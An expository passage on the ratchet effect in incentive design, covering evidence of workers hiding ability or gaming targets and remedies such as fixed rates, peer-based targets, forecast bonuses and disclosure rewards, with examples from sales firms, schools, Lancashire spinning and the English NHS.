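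Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing the ratchet would raise sales by 34 to 39 per cent. They treat this as an upper limit, because no company could credibly promise never to look at past sales. The estimate is far larger than the 0.1 per cent slowdown among the warehouse recruits. CCU's salespeople had years to learn how their supervisors behaved, and they faced a dominant employer with few competitors for their labour. However, the reorganisation changed more than the goals, and some of the other changes may have affected strict and lenient teams differently. Bojilov and colleagues checked for this using survey data and units that had used the formula all along, and the results make it less likely but do not rule it out.

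They also found that, after everyone had moved to the formula, daily sales fell as salespeople approached their monthly goal. Salespeople who had already sold 90 to 100 per cent of their goal sold 11.8 per cent less that day than those still under 80 per cent. Those beyond 120 per cent sold 27 per cent less.

This pattern is weaker evidence of downplaying than the comparison between supervisors. The commission stops rising at 125 per cent of the goal, which gives people near that point a reason to ease off even if next month's goal is fixed. Shops that stocked up early in the month may also have had no room for more. A union document does quote an employee as saying "I just meet the goals", and links the remark to fear of higher goals.

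**Schools that pass their pupils on.** Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, tested for holding back without relying on a change in how targets are updated. From the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid a bonus to the principal and all the teachers of a school whose pupils improved enough. The target depended on the pupils' scores the year before, so a good result in grade 4 made the bonus harder to earn in grade 5.

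Excellent grade 5 results raise a school's own next target if it runs to grade 8, but if it ends with grade 5, they raise the target only for the school that takes the pupils next. If teachers were holding back for fear of the next target, fifth-graders should have done better at schools that ended with grade 5.

Macartney could not simply compare scores, because most of the schools running to grade 8 are in rural areas and differ in other ways. He compared how much scores rose after the reform. He then subtracted the corresponding gap in grade 4, to remove trends that affected whole schools. With full allowance for differences in pupils and teachers, the calculation runs as follows:

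| Rise in average score after the reform | Schools ending at grade 5 | Schools ending at grade 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |
| Grade 4 | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |
| Grade 5 gap minus grade 4 gap | | | 0.99 |

The 0.99 points equal 5.9 per cent of a standard deviation in fifth-grade scores. Macartney cites research in which teachers account for 8 to 15 per cent of a standard deviation, so the effect is not trivial. The estimate may be too low, since part of the grade 4 gap that he subtracts could come from holding back. When he left out schools that had added or dropped grades, the estimate rose to 1.66 points, but a similar comparison with schools ending at grade 6 became too imprecise to be sure of.

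The gap could have arisen without any teacher holding back, if principals moved their best teachers into the grades where good results would not hurt the school later. Macartney found that teachers who had stayed in the same grade accounted for about half of the effect, and concluded that effort was probably the main cause and reassignment a secondary one. Either would count as downplaying by the school, but they call for different remedies.

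Inflated scores could produce the same pattern. A school that coaches its fifth-graders narrowly for the test, or corrects their answer sheets, leaves the next school with a target based on inflated scores. A school that keeps its pupils has to meet that target itself, so it has less reason to inflate. Separating the two explanations would require an independent measure, such as the same pupils' scores on a different test the following autumn. If their teachers had worked harder, the pupils should keep at least some of the gain, whereas most of an inflated gain would disappear.

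**Rising targets.** Many companies raise targets after a good year, but this alone does not show that their staff are holding back. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer use a formal model to show that tests in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where there is none. Suppose the technician's target rises from 8 repairs a day to 9 after a good year, but she has meanwhile learned enough to do 12 a day instead of 10. She can now beat her target by 3 repairs instead of 2, so the good year has not left her worse off.

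Matějka and his colleagues therefore base their own test on the managers' difficulty ratings described earlier. The ratings fell after good years, so they reject the ratchet effect for that group. But the ratings are self-reported, and a manager who has learned to call every target difficult may do the same in a survey. The test also measures whether good results bring a penalty, which is only indirect evidence of how much work people withhold.

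In *Searching for Ratchet Effects in Agricultural Contracts*, Allen and Lueck (1999) tested for ratchet effects in farm leases from the Great Plains, where some tenants pay the landowner a fixed cash rent and others pay a share of the crop. A share tenant who expects a good harvest to bring tougher terms has a reason to hold back. Allen and Lueck found limited evidence of a ratchet effect within share contracts, and no evidence that it affected the choice between cash and share contracts.

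Cardella and Depew suggest that the effect may not matter much in modern farming, or that the leases may not have differed in ways that would reveal it. Bojilov and colleagues suggest that strong competition may have protected the tenants. Allen and Lueck studied the contracts, so a tenant might have been holding back in the field even if the terms of his lease didn't reflect it.

**Bunching.** Records can also show results piling up at a particular number. Suppose the printer company pays its bonus at 8 repairs and tends to raise the target after a good quarter. With invented numbers, 100 days of logs might look like this:

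| Repairs logged | Honest logs, full effort | Holding back | Padding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| 9 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 or more | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Downplaying and manipulation can both produce a large number of days with exactly 8 repairs, so to tell them apart a manager has to look at the other days. Holding back reduces the number of days with 9 or more repairs, and padding reduces the number with 7 or fewer. If both kinds of day are rarer than expected, probably some technicians are stopping early while others are padding their logs, or the same technicians are moving repairs from good days to bad ones.

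To tell whether days are missing, the manager needs some idea of what honest logs would look like. Logs from before the scheme began may help if the work has not changed. He should also rule out ordinary explanations, such as a van that carries parts for only eight printers. Even a clear gap above eight repairs a day may only mean that the company pays too little for a ninth.

### Scores below chance

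If every question in a test has two possible answers, a person who knows nothing will get about half right by guessing. To do much worse, she has to recognise the right answers and avoid them.

Clinicians use forced-choice tests when they suspect somebody of feigning memory loss, for instance to win compensation. They might show the patient 50 pictures of ordinary objects, then 50 pairs, each with one picture from the first set and one new one, and ask her to pick the familiar picture in each pair. If she remembers nothing, her score will be distributed like the number of heads in 50 coin tosses, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of √(50 × ½ × ½), or about 3.5. She would then have about a 3 per cent chance of getting 18 or fewer right, and about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting 15 or fewer.

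A score of 15 is therefore strong evidence that she recognised many of the pictures. The odds that she is honest also depend on how common faking is among the people the clinic tests, so they are not simply 1 in 300. If 3,000 people with no memory at all took the test, about ten would score that low by chance. But few patients remember nothing, and anyone who remembers a little will tend to score above 25, so false alarms should be rarer than that.

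The test misses most careful fakers. A patient who recognises every picture can deliberately get 20 wrong and score 30, which looks like a poor but genuine memory. The test also works badly on patients who recognise few of the pictures. A patient who recognises 20 of the 50, gets all of those wrong and guesses the rest will score 15 on average. If she recognises only 10, she will average 20, and about one in ten people who honestly guessed every answer would score that low.

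Clinicians can catch more fakers by comparing a patient's score with the scores of people known to be impaired. If people with serious brain injuries usually get 45 pictures right, a score of 30 is suspicious even though it is above chance. The automatic checks on concussion baselines also use such cut-offs. Failing one is weaker evidence of faking than scoring below chance, because an honest patient may be unusually ill, tired or confused.

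Below-chance scores can have innocent causes too. A patient who misunderstands the instructions and picks the unfamiliar picture each time may score close to zero. Honest people can also easily do worse than chance on questions with a tempting wrong answer, so the test needs questions on which somebody who doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any of the options.

The printer company cannot compare a job log with chance, since no number of repairs corresponds to guessing. It could make the comparison if it set new technicians' targets using a written test that listed two possible faults for each broken printer. Guessing would get an average of 25 out of 50, so a technician who got 15 would almost certainly know more than she was showing, but the company still wouldn't know how many printers she could repair in a day. Researchers use the same arithmetic on language models, which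 take many tests of this form.

A technician who wanted a high score might instead get the questions in advance. She might then score 48 on those and only 30 on new questions of the same difficulty, which would suggest rule manipulation. If she were downplaying, she would do badly on both sets as long as she thought a low score would get her an easier target.

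## Removing the reward for a weak result

A technician who stops at 8 repairs to keep her target from rising will do more once logging 10 can no longer count against her. The company can arrange this in several ways, but it should first work out how much it already loses because she hides how much she can do.

In the earlier example, where a repair takes effort worth $6 to an able technician and $9 to a less able one, the company pays the able one $84 a day, which includes an information rent of $24. She would clear the same $24 by pretending to be less able and collecting $72 for 8 repairs, so a manager who may resent paying the rent doesn't avoid it by leaving her in that job. Moving her to the $84 job costs the company $12 more a day and brings in two more repairs, so the company gains if a repair is worth more than $6.

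The company can reduce the rent by making the low-paid job smaller. Each repair it removes from that job makes imitating a less able technician worth $3 a day less to an able one, which saves the company $3 on every able technician. But it also loses a repair from every less able one. If a repair is worth $20 and costs $9 in pay, that loss is $11, so the cut is profitable only if able technicians outnumber the less able by nearly four to one. Otherwise, the company usually does better to keep paying the rent and get more work in return.

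### Promising not to use the result

If the company promised to keep the target at 8 whatever the log showed, and the technician believed it, she would keep the full $12 for every extra repair, so she would do all ten. But employers who made such promises have put new workers on the job at a lower rate, or reclassified the job so that the promise no longer covered it.

*When Piece Rates Work* (Huberman, 1995) explains how competition can force employers to cut piece rates even when they did not set out to cheat their workers. A firm installs a new machine without changing the piece rate, and its workers earn more as they get better at running it. Then a former employee opens a rival workshop, teaches newcomers the same technique, pays them a lower rate and undersells the first firm. One American shoe manufacturer worked out his own workers' average output, but he set the rate only after comparing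 it with what other factories paid.

Carmichael and MacLeod (2000), in *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They find that firms in a competitive environment inevitably cut piece rates, and workers respond by restricting output and keeping good ideas to themselves. Some firms that face less competition, however, can use piece rates to win their workers' cooperation. They say this prediction fits cotton spinning in nineteenth-century England and the Lincoln Electric Company, an American manufacturer of welding equipment. Lincoln Electric suggests that a modern company can win cooperation this way, but a single famous company is poor evidence of how many others could.

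**The Lancashire price lists.** Spinners across the Lancashire cotton industry worked on mules, long machines that spun hundreds of threads at once, and they held back output when employers cut their rates. Huberman (1991), in *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution*, studied the record books of M'Connel and Kennedy, a leading Manchester firm, and found that even this firm had to accept stable rates because its spinners would not produce more without a share of the gains.

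In 1813, employers and spinners in Bolton agreed on a list of prices per pound of yarn. It paid more for finer yarn, but the price was the same whatever machine the spinner used. Mules were growing quickly, from about 144 spindles in 1790 to 600 in the 1820s, and employers complained that workers would take all the gains from longer ones. After a bitter strike in 1822–23, the employers won a list that paid less per pound on longer mules. A Manchester list of 1829, based on Bolton's, paid 7½ pence a pound for one grade of yarn on a mule with 300 spindles, and 6¼ pence on one with 468. If output rose in proportion to the spindles, a spinner who moved to the longer mule made 56 per cent more yarn and earned 30 per cent more. The rate for a given mule did not depend on output, so a spinner who worked faster kept the whole gain.

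Oldham's employers adopted a different list in 1872, after a strike by about 20,000 workers. They set the rate for each kind of mule by dividing a standard weekly wage by its normal output. Later versions split the gains from faster machines between employers and spinners. According to Huberman, labour costs per unit fell by 15 per cent under the Oldham list between 1876 and 1907, compared with 2 per cent under Bolton's. An employer who promises a rate should therefore say which equipment it covers and how the two sides will share the gains from improvements.

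No court enforced these lists. Newspapers on both sides printed the names of firms that broke agreements, and a report from the 1847–48 recession named a Bolton firm known as a rate cutter for more than 35 years. In the mid-1890s a mill in Darwen began spinning fine yarn at Oldham prices, which were lower than Bolton's for that work. Its workers objected, most other employers in the region supported them, and the mill went back to coarse yarn.

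The lists probably did lead workers to put in more effort, although the evidence is indirect. Adjusted for shorter hours, pay in Oldham rose 32 per cent between 1870 and 1900. Huberman attributes 5 points of that to higher list prices and about 15 to the workers' share of gains from better machinery. He attributes the remaining 12 to harder work, but that figure would also include the effect of any other cause he did not measure.

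Huberman contrasts Lancashire with Fall River, Massachusetts, where mills used the same machines and many spinners had come from Lancashire, but employers went on cutting rates. He thinks the price lists failed there because workers moved around too much for either side to build a reputation. Another historian, Isaac Cohen, thinks Fall River's employers were better at defeating the union. If Cohen is right, an employer cannot copy Lancashire's success just by publishing a price list.

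Fixed rates also caused problems in Lancashire. Some employers bought cheaper cotton, which broke more often and made the spinners' work harder, while others paid for a coarser grade of yarn than the spinners had produced. The mills also kept using mules longer than they should have, because switching to the newer method of ring spinning would have meant renegotiating everything.

A company that breaks a promise to one technician may lose the trust of the others. Ekmekci and colleagues show that this risk can make a promise credible even when no contract binds the company beyond the current period. In their model, able agents reveal their ability a few at a time. If the principal breaks its word to any of them, everyone sees it, and those who haven't yet revealed their ability keep hiding it.

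Suppose the company sets the low-paid job at 4 repairs a day, so that an able technician who takes it by concealing her ability clears $12 a day. Anyone who reveals that she is able gets $90 a day for 10 repairs for five years, and $60 a day after that. A less able technician gains nothing by posing as able and then leaving, since 10 repairs would take effort worth exactly $90 to her. The able technician clears $30 a day for five years. If she values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, this is worth about $123 to her, while clearing $12 a day for ever is worth $120, so she reveals her ability.

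The company could then cut her pay to $60 and save $30 a day. It keeps her pay higher only because other able technicians have yet to come forward. If they all did so in the first year, the company would lose nothing by breaking its promise. Ekmekci and colleagues therefore find that agents must reveal themselves gradually. They also find that, when everyone is patient enough, the arrangement works only if the information still to come is worth more to the principal than the cost of keeping its promises, which includes the higher pay and the losses from giving people too much or too little work.

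In the full model, an able worker's pay and workload jump when she comes forward, then decline over several periods. Ekmekci and colleagues see a similar pattern in IT consulting and entertainment. The model has an unlimited supply of workers, but a company with a dozen technicians would eventually run out unless it kept hiring. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that employers encourage staff to talk informally so that news of a broken promise spreads. This carries a risk, because talking also helped volunteers in Cardella and Depew's envelope-stuffing experiment agree to hold back.

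A company may intend to keep its promise, or face a heavy penalty for breaking it, without its workers knowing. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a principal whose temptation to break a contract is private information. In the main example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate, and a court will seize her assets if she fails to repay. In the model's units, a borrower known to have assets of 0.75 can credibly offer 50 per cent, attracts an investment of 0.5 and gains 0.25. One known to have only 0.24 can credibly offer 20 per cent, attracts 0.2 and gains 0.16.

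If investors can't see the assets, the poorer borrower will copy the 50 per cent offer, take the larger investment and default. Li proves that both borrowers then end up with the poorer one's gain of 0.16, however rare poor borrowers are. The proof relies on a standard assumption about how investors interpret an unexpected offer. Public information about the borrower helps only when it rules out the worst case.

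By analogy, if technicians think that even a few managers would raise their targets after promising not to, they may trust an honest manager's promise no more than a dishonest one's. She could instead put the target in a contract, with a penalty for raising it that the technicians can read and enforce. But Li's borrower and investor deal with each other only once, and Li notes that earlier research on repeated dealings reached the opposite conclusion. A manager who has not raised targets for ten years has given her staff some evidence that she keeps her promises, which a first-time borrower cannot give an investor.

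### Separating the result from the agent's next target

A technician loses nothing by producing a good result if somebody else has to meet the higher target that follows. *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations* (Ickes and Samuelson, 1987) uses this idea to explain why Soviet enterprises and the American military routinely moved people between jobs, even though each move wasted skills that were useful only in the old job. It assumes that the employer doesn't know how productive each job is. A worker in an easy job would normally hide that it is easy, but she has no reason to if she will move on before the employer resets the target.

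An employer that moves workers between districts has to weigh the extra effort against the lost skill. Suppose a technician who stays in one district holds back 2 repairs a day, or 500 over a year of 250 working days. If she moves, she does 3 fewer repairs a day for her first 60 days while she learns the new buildings and machines, a loss of 180 repairs. One move a year is therefore worthwhile, but four would lose 720 repairs, more than the 500 the company could gain.

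Rotation works badly when the technician is hiding her own ability, because her ability moves with her, and her record usually does too. It also fails if two technicians swap districts every year, since each will come back to the target she raised. And the company has to keep moving people even when it finds someone who is exceptionally good where she is. Charness and colleagues point out that rotation in this theory is itself a commitment that an employer with market power makes in advance.

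The North Carolina schools whose pupils left after grade 5 were in a similar position, because their good results raised the targets that another school had to meet.

**Targets based on other people's results.** The company can also leave each technician where she is and base her target on her colleagues' logs. If the calculation excludes her own log, an extra repair doesn't affect her target. Many employers instead use a team average, which includes her own result but gives it little weight.

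The formula for a moving target shows how much this helps. A technician whose target moves each year by half the gap between her result and the target keeps only 17 per cent of her bonus, at an interest rate of 10 per cent. Suppose the target moves by half the gap between the target and the average of *n* technicians. An extra repair by one of them raises the average by 1/*n*, so the later cost to her is also divided by *n*. With *k* as the fraction by which the target moves and *r* as the interest rate, she keeps

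1 − *k*/(*n*(*r* + *k*))

of the bonus. That comes to 58 per cent in a pair, 83 per cent in a team of five and 96 per cent in a team of twenty.

But if all five members of a team do an extra repair, the average rises by a full repair, and each of them still keeps only 17 per cent. They would gain by agreeing to slow down, which a small team that eats lunch together could probably do. The risk of such an agreement is lower when the comparison group is large and scattered, as it was for the American training agencies whose standard was based on the 25th percentile of centres nationwide.

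Comparison with peers also allows for shared problems, because a shortage of parts lowers everybody's results and therefore everybody's target. But the comparison is unfair to people whose work is harder than their colleagues'. A technician whose district is full of old printers could face a target she can't reach unless the company adjusts it for local conditions. If the company bases that adjustment on her own past results, it brings the ratchet back.

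### Giving agents somewhere else to go

An able worker has less to fear from revealing her ability if she can take it to another employer. Yoshitsugu Kanemoto and Bentley MacLeod showed in 1992 that competition between employers for workers can eliminate the ratchet effect, even when other employers have not seen a worker's earlier results. As Charness and colleagues explain the argument, an abler worker produces more wherever she goes, so she can get better terms elsewhere and her current employer cannot keep her on worse ones.

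Charness and colleagues tested this with 159 people from engineering and business schools in France. Some played firms that owned a food stand on a campus, and others played talented workers who rented it. A worker chose an output of 100 or 50 and kept what the stand earned after rent. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two thirds of the workforce. They always chose 50 and refused any stand with a high rent.

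Each round had two stages. In the first, which represented one week, the rent was 15. The firm saw the worker's output but not her talent. In the second, which represented two weeks, the firm charged either 30 or 66. The talented worker's payoffs, after the cost of her effort, were as follows:

| First-stage choice | First stage | Rent the firm then charges | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
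| High output (shows talent) | 100 − 50 − 15 = 35 | 66 | 200 − 100 − 66 = 34 | 69 |
| Low output (hides talent) | 50 − 12.5 − 15 = 22.5 | 30 | 200 − 100 − 30 = 70 | 92.5 |

A talented worker who hides her talent loses 12.5 at first and gains 36 later. This works because a firm that sees low output does better to charge 30, which any worker will accept. Charging 66 would earn the firm more only if it thought the chance of having a talented worker was above 5 in 11, and the chance was 1 in 3.

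Participants played under one of three arrangements. In the first, each worker dealt with a single firm throughout the round. In the second, there were twice as many firms as workers, so two firms made offers to each worker. In the third, there were twice as many workers as firms, and a firm could offer the stand in the second stage to someone who had been out of work in the first. Everyone began with five one-stage practice rounds, in which hiding could bring no benefit.

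| | No competition | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High output in one-stage rounds | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| High output in the first of two stages | 38% | 100% | 88% |
| Firms charging 66 after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Firms charging 66 after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |
| Talented workers' average earnings | 80 | 104 | 44 |
| Firms' average earnings | 47 | 23 | 51 |

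The first three rows of figures for workers who faced no competition leave little doubt that they were hiding their talent. The same people had nearly always produced the high output when there was no second stage. When there was a second stage, nine of the 14 rarely produced it, and mostly in the early rounds. Four always chose the high output, apparently because they had not understood why they might hide their talent.

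When two firms competed for each worker, nobody hid their ability. The rival firm had not seen the worker's first-stage output, and since there was only a one in three chance that she was talented, it had good reason to charge 30. Her old firm had to match that price to keep her, even if it knew she was talented. On 48 occasions the old firm asked a talented worker for 66 while the rival asked for 30, and the worker left every time.

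The result with surplus workers is more surprising, because firms did exploit what they learned. Nearly all of them charged the high rent after a high output. But hiding talent was no longer worthwhile, because after a low output a firm gave its second-stage offer to the other worker 37 per cent of the time, and often charged 66 anyway. A rough calculation from the firms' actual choices suggests that a talented worker with a stand would have made about 62 by hiding her talent and about 69 by showing it.

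Talented workers earned the most when firms competed for them and the least when the workers competed with one another, although some of the low average comes from workers who had no stand for part of the round. Firms' average earnings halved when they had to compete for workers, partly because half of them had no worker, so an employer would not normally choose to face more competition for its staff. A government might choose to increase that competition, for example by restricting contracts that stop people from working for a rival.

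There were only three sessions of each kind, but the results did not overlap. Talented workers hid their ability in 52 to 74 per cent of cases without competition, in 4 to 27 per cent when workers were in surplus, and never when firms competed for them. Charness and colleagues kept the two possible rents the same throughout. Real competition would also change the general level of pay, which they think would have strengthened the effect.

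Competition prevents holding back here, yet Carmichael and MacLeod blame it for rate cuts. The difference probably depends on what the worker is hiding. A talented stallholder takes her talent with her, so a rival will compete for it, but a spinner who finds a faster way to run a mule cannot stop a rival from copying it and teaching it to cheaper workers. Similarly, Charness and colleagues point out that outside offers do not protect workers in models where the workers know more about the firm's technology than the firm does. The spinners of Fall River could change mills easily, but their employers still cut rates.

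### Paying for an accurate forecast

Sometimes the principal needs to know in advance what an agent will produce. The printer company has to order parts and promise customers a date, so it asks each technician how many repairs she expects to do. If it uses her answer to set her target, she will give a low number.

Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), analysed a bonus formula that Soviet planners introduced in 1971 to deal with this. The planners propose a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The enterprise then replaces the target with its own forecast, and the formula uses three rates:

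- Raising the forecast by one unit raises the planned bonus by the middle rate.
- Each unit produced above the forecast adds the lowest rate.
- Each unit short of the forecast costs the highest rate.

Suppose the rates are $1, $2 and $3, the tentative target for ten working days is 80 repairs and the tentative bonus is $160. A technician will do 100 repairs whatever she forecasts. If she forecasts 80, she gets $160 plus $1 for each of the 20 extra repairs, or $180. If she forecasts 100, the planned bonus rises by $2 × 20, and she gets $200. If she forecasts 120, the planned bonus is $240, but she falls 20 repairs short and loses $3 for each, which leaves $180.

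The same rates work for technicians of different ability:

| Repairs she will do | Bonus if she forecasts 80 | Bonus if she forecasts 100 | Bonus if she forecasts 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | **$160** | $140 | $120 |
| 100 | $180 | **$200** | $180 |
| 120 | $200 | $220 | **$240** |

Each technician does best by telling the truth, and the company doesn't need to know which ones are abler. It still pays a rent, because the abler technicians earn larger bonuses for work they find easier.

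Few people know exactly what they will produce. Raising a forecast by one repair gains the technician $1 if she turns out to reach it, because a promised repair earns $2 and an unexpected one only $1. It loses her $1 if she falls short. She therefore picks a number that she has an even chance of reaching. In general, Weitzman shows, the chance of reaching the best forecast is

(highest rate − middle rate) / (highest rate − lowest rate)

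With rates of 1, 2 and 5, the chance would be three in four, so she would forecast more cautiously. People who dislike risk would be more cautious still.

Weitzman suggests that the middle rate reflect the value to the principal of a unit promised in advance, the lowest rate the value of an unexpected unit, and the highest rate the harm done by a missing one. If the principal must pay a customer a penalty for a missing repair, the top rate should be high. These rates also affect effort. Once the technician has promised 100 repairs, she will do another repair to avoid a shortfall as long as the effort is worth less than $3 to her, but she will go beyond 100 only if the effort for each extra repair is worth less than $1.

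He also proposes using the formula for government projects whose costs only the contractor can estimate, such as a pilot nuclear reactor. Cheng (2022), in *Combining Company's Objectives and Forecast under the Soviet Incentive System*, adapts the formula for paying staff who collect customers' debts, and argues that a good scheme depends mainly on how the company sets its own objective.

The ratchet can return through the tentative target. Suppose the company moves the next tentative target halfway towards the technician's forecast and leaves the tentative bonus at $160. By forecasting 100 instead of 80, she raises the next target by 10. At $2 a repair, this takes $20 off her next bonus, which cancels the $20 she gained by forecasting honestly. If the target stays higher after that, she loses money overall. If the company also uses her results to set targets, she has a reason to do fewer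 repairs as well.

Weitzman acknowledges that the formula does not eliminate this problem. The planners intended to set the targets and rates at the start of each five-year plan and keep them fixed, which should have delayed the penalty for a good forecast. But Soviet authorities had sometimes changed bonus schemes to even out what different enterprises received, and Weitzman could not yet tell how closely they would follow the new rules. Planners could break a promise to keep the tentative targets fixed, and by the last year of a plan that promise would soon expire. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's article, Snowberger (1977) began the analysis of how firms would react if planners adjusted the tentative targets to past performance.

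A company that doesn't need forecasts can avoid the formula by paying a fixed amount per repair, with no target. It would still have to convince its technicians that the amount will stay fixed.

### Rewarding prompt disclosure

Some agents hide a single discovery, and the principal wants to learn of it early. A branch manager at the printer company knows when one of her trainees has become good enough to work on large office machines, but she keeps quiet because head office would move the trainee at once. *Screening for Breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2021) uses this kind of talent-hoarding as an example, along with firms that discover a cleaner but more expensive production process. In the paper's model, the firm can't use the cleaner process without the regulator's knowledge, but it can choose when to reveal the discovery.

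They ask how a principal that can commit to its terms should treat an agent who may have something to disclose. They propose offering good terms until a deadline, and worse terms afterward if the agent has disclosed nothing. At every moment, the reward for disclosing should just equal what the agent would get by staying silent.

Suppose the branch manager's normal budget is worth $20 a day to her. Head office announces that after the first 100 working days of a 250-day year, any manager who has not put a trainee forward will have a smaller budget, worth $5 a day. With no discounting, a manager who stays silent all year gets 100 × $20 + 150 × $5 = $2,750. The terms for speaking up then follow:

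| Day of disclosure | Received by then | Needed for the rest of the year | Per remaining day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $2,750 | $11.00 |
| 60 | $1,200 | $1,550 | $8.16 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $750 | $5.00 |

Every row adds up to $2,750, so the manager gains nothing by waiting. A slightly higher reward would make her prefer to speak up at once. Without a deadline, she could stay silent for the whole year and receive $5,000, so head office would have to offer that much for a disclosure on the first day.

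The deadline saves this money but hurts managers who have nothing to disclose. A branch whose trainees are all still learning loses part of its budget on day 100, and head office can't tell it apart from a branch that is hoarding. Curello and Sinander find that the best deadline depends on how likely the discovery is to have happened by a given date, and that an abrupt deadline is best when each dollar of benefit withheld from the agent harms the principal by the same amount. Withholding benefits harms the principal because the normal level was the principal's own first choice before the discovery. In other cases, the terms may need to decline gradually.

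Curello and Sinander mainly apply their analysis to unemployment insurance, where the discovery is a job offer. Germany and France pay a generous benefit until a deadline and a low one afterwards, while Italy reduces the benefit gradually. They argue that a deadline is close to the best policy if people's well-being rises fairly steadily with what they can spend, or if tax revenue matters little. If neither is true, a gradual reduction could do substantially better.

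The scheme depends on head office being able to test trainees, so that a manager can't win the reward by putting forward somebody who isn't ready. Head office must also keep paying the reward after it has learned what it wanted to know, and must cut the budgets even of managers it believes to be honest. If it doesn't cut those budgets, other managers will learn to wait.

### Choosing a remedy

The best choice depends largely on what the agent is hiding and from whom. An employer might also keep the ratchet and hide it in a complicated formula. The warehouse recruits in an earlier experiment barely reacted to such a formula, but this approach would work only until somebody explained the formula to the workers.

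| Situation | Remedy | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| The same people will do the same work for years | Fix the rate or target for a stated period | Does the promise cover new staff, renamed jobs and new equipment? |
| Many agents work for one principal and hear how it treats the others | Have able agents come forward gradually, and pay most of their reward early | Will there always be more to come, and would they hear of a broken promise? |
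| The agent is hiding how easy the job is | Rotate people before resetting targets | How much skill does each move waste, and does anyone return to the same job? |
| Many people do comparable work | Base each target on other people's results | Are there few enough of them to agree on a slower pace? |
| The agent is hiding her own ability, which others could use | Make it easier for her to leave | Do rivals exist, and would they value that ability? |
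| The principal needs to know output in advance | Pay for accurate forecasts | Will forecasts stay out of later targets? |
| The agent may discover something and can prove it | Reward disclosure, with terms that worsen over time | Can the principal bear to penalise people who have found nothing? |
| Losing brings a better draw or prize | Change the prizes, as the NBA did with its draft lottery | Is there still a place worth losing for? |
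| Agents differ little in ability | Accept some holding back | Would telling them apart cost more than it gained? |

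## Checking that a remedy does not invite rule manipulation

A promise to keep the technician's target at 8 makes both real repairs and padded entries more profitable for her. In the earlier example, where the target moved halfway towards her log each year, the $12 payment for an extra repair was worth only $2 to her, whether or not the repair took place. If splitting an entry costs her $3 in time and worry, the moving target discouraged her from doing it, just as it discouraged real repairs. With a fixed target she keeps the full $12, so she gains $9 from each split entry.

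Paying more for each extra repair has the same drawback. At $24 a repair, she has more reason to do a ninth, but also to invent one. Keeping a rule the same for years also gives people time to find its gaps.

Holding back can take two forms that call for opposite remedies. Bevan and Hood point out that setting one target for every hospital weakens the ratchet effect but lets the best hospitals' performance fall to the target, and that basing each hospital's target on its own past results has the opposite effects.

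### Targets in the English health service

From 2001, the British government gave each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) a rating of zero to three stars. The fifth and final set of ratings appeared in July 2005, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). The stars combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted as "key". Managers of organisations that did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs.

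Reported performance improved greatly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments, and by spring 2004, 5.3 per cent did. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000, but three years later the worst managed nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, where governments did not use star ratings.

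Bevan and Hood found signs of both holding back and manipulation behind these figures. The evidence of a ratchet is the thinnest and predates the star ratings. It comes from a study they cite, which found clear ratchet effects in the NHS's cost targets in the 1990s. They also describe ambulance services that aimed to meet the 75 per cent target but not beat it. Some had allegedly moved their depots from the countryside into towns. This helped them reach the target but left rural patients waiting longer, so the services could not exceed the target by much.

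The evidence of manipulation is much stronger:

- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Their records showed a spike at eight minutes where an honest record would have tailed off.
- Ambulance services classed anything from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent of emergency calls as life-threatening, which left plenty of room for choosing the calls that counted.
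- Hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Some met a separate target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.
- Auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19, and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result.

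From studies like these, Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that manipulated their results at between 7 and 33 per cent. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true share could lie outside that range. Patient surveys give some idea of how much of the improvement was real. In 2004–05 the official figures showed hospitals seeing 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients reported being seen that quickly, up from 69 per cent two years earlier.

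Later assessments of the approach to waiting times have been more favourable. A London School of Economics (LSE) summary of Bevan's research quotes Nicholas Timmins, who wrote that there was "no doubt" that the approach had worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times. Bevan worked at LSE, so the summary was unlikely to quote a critic, but the comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom supports Timmins. The four health services were very similar apart from how governments ran them, according to *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a case study written for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. This evidence doesn't show how much care suffered where there were no targets.

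### Keeping the weights uncertain

Bevan and Hood thought that publishing every detail of a target in advance almost invited manipulation, and suggested making the details less predictable. Exams already work this way. A student who doesn't know which questions will come up is safest revising the whole syllabus, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 about tests for civil servants.

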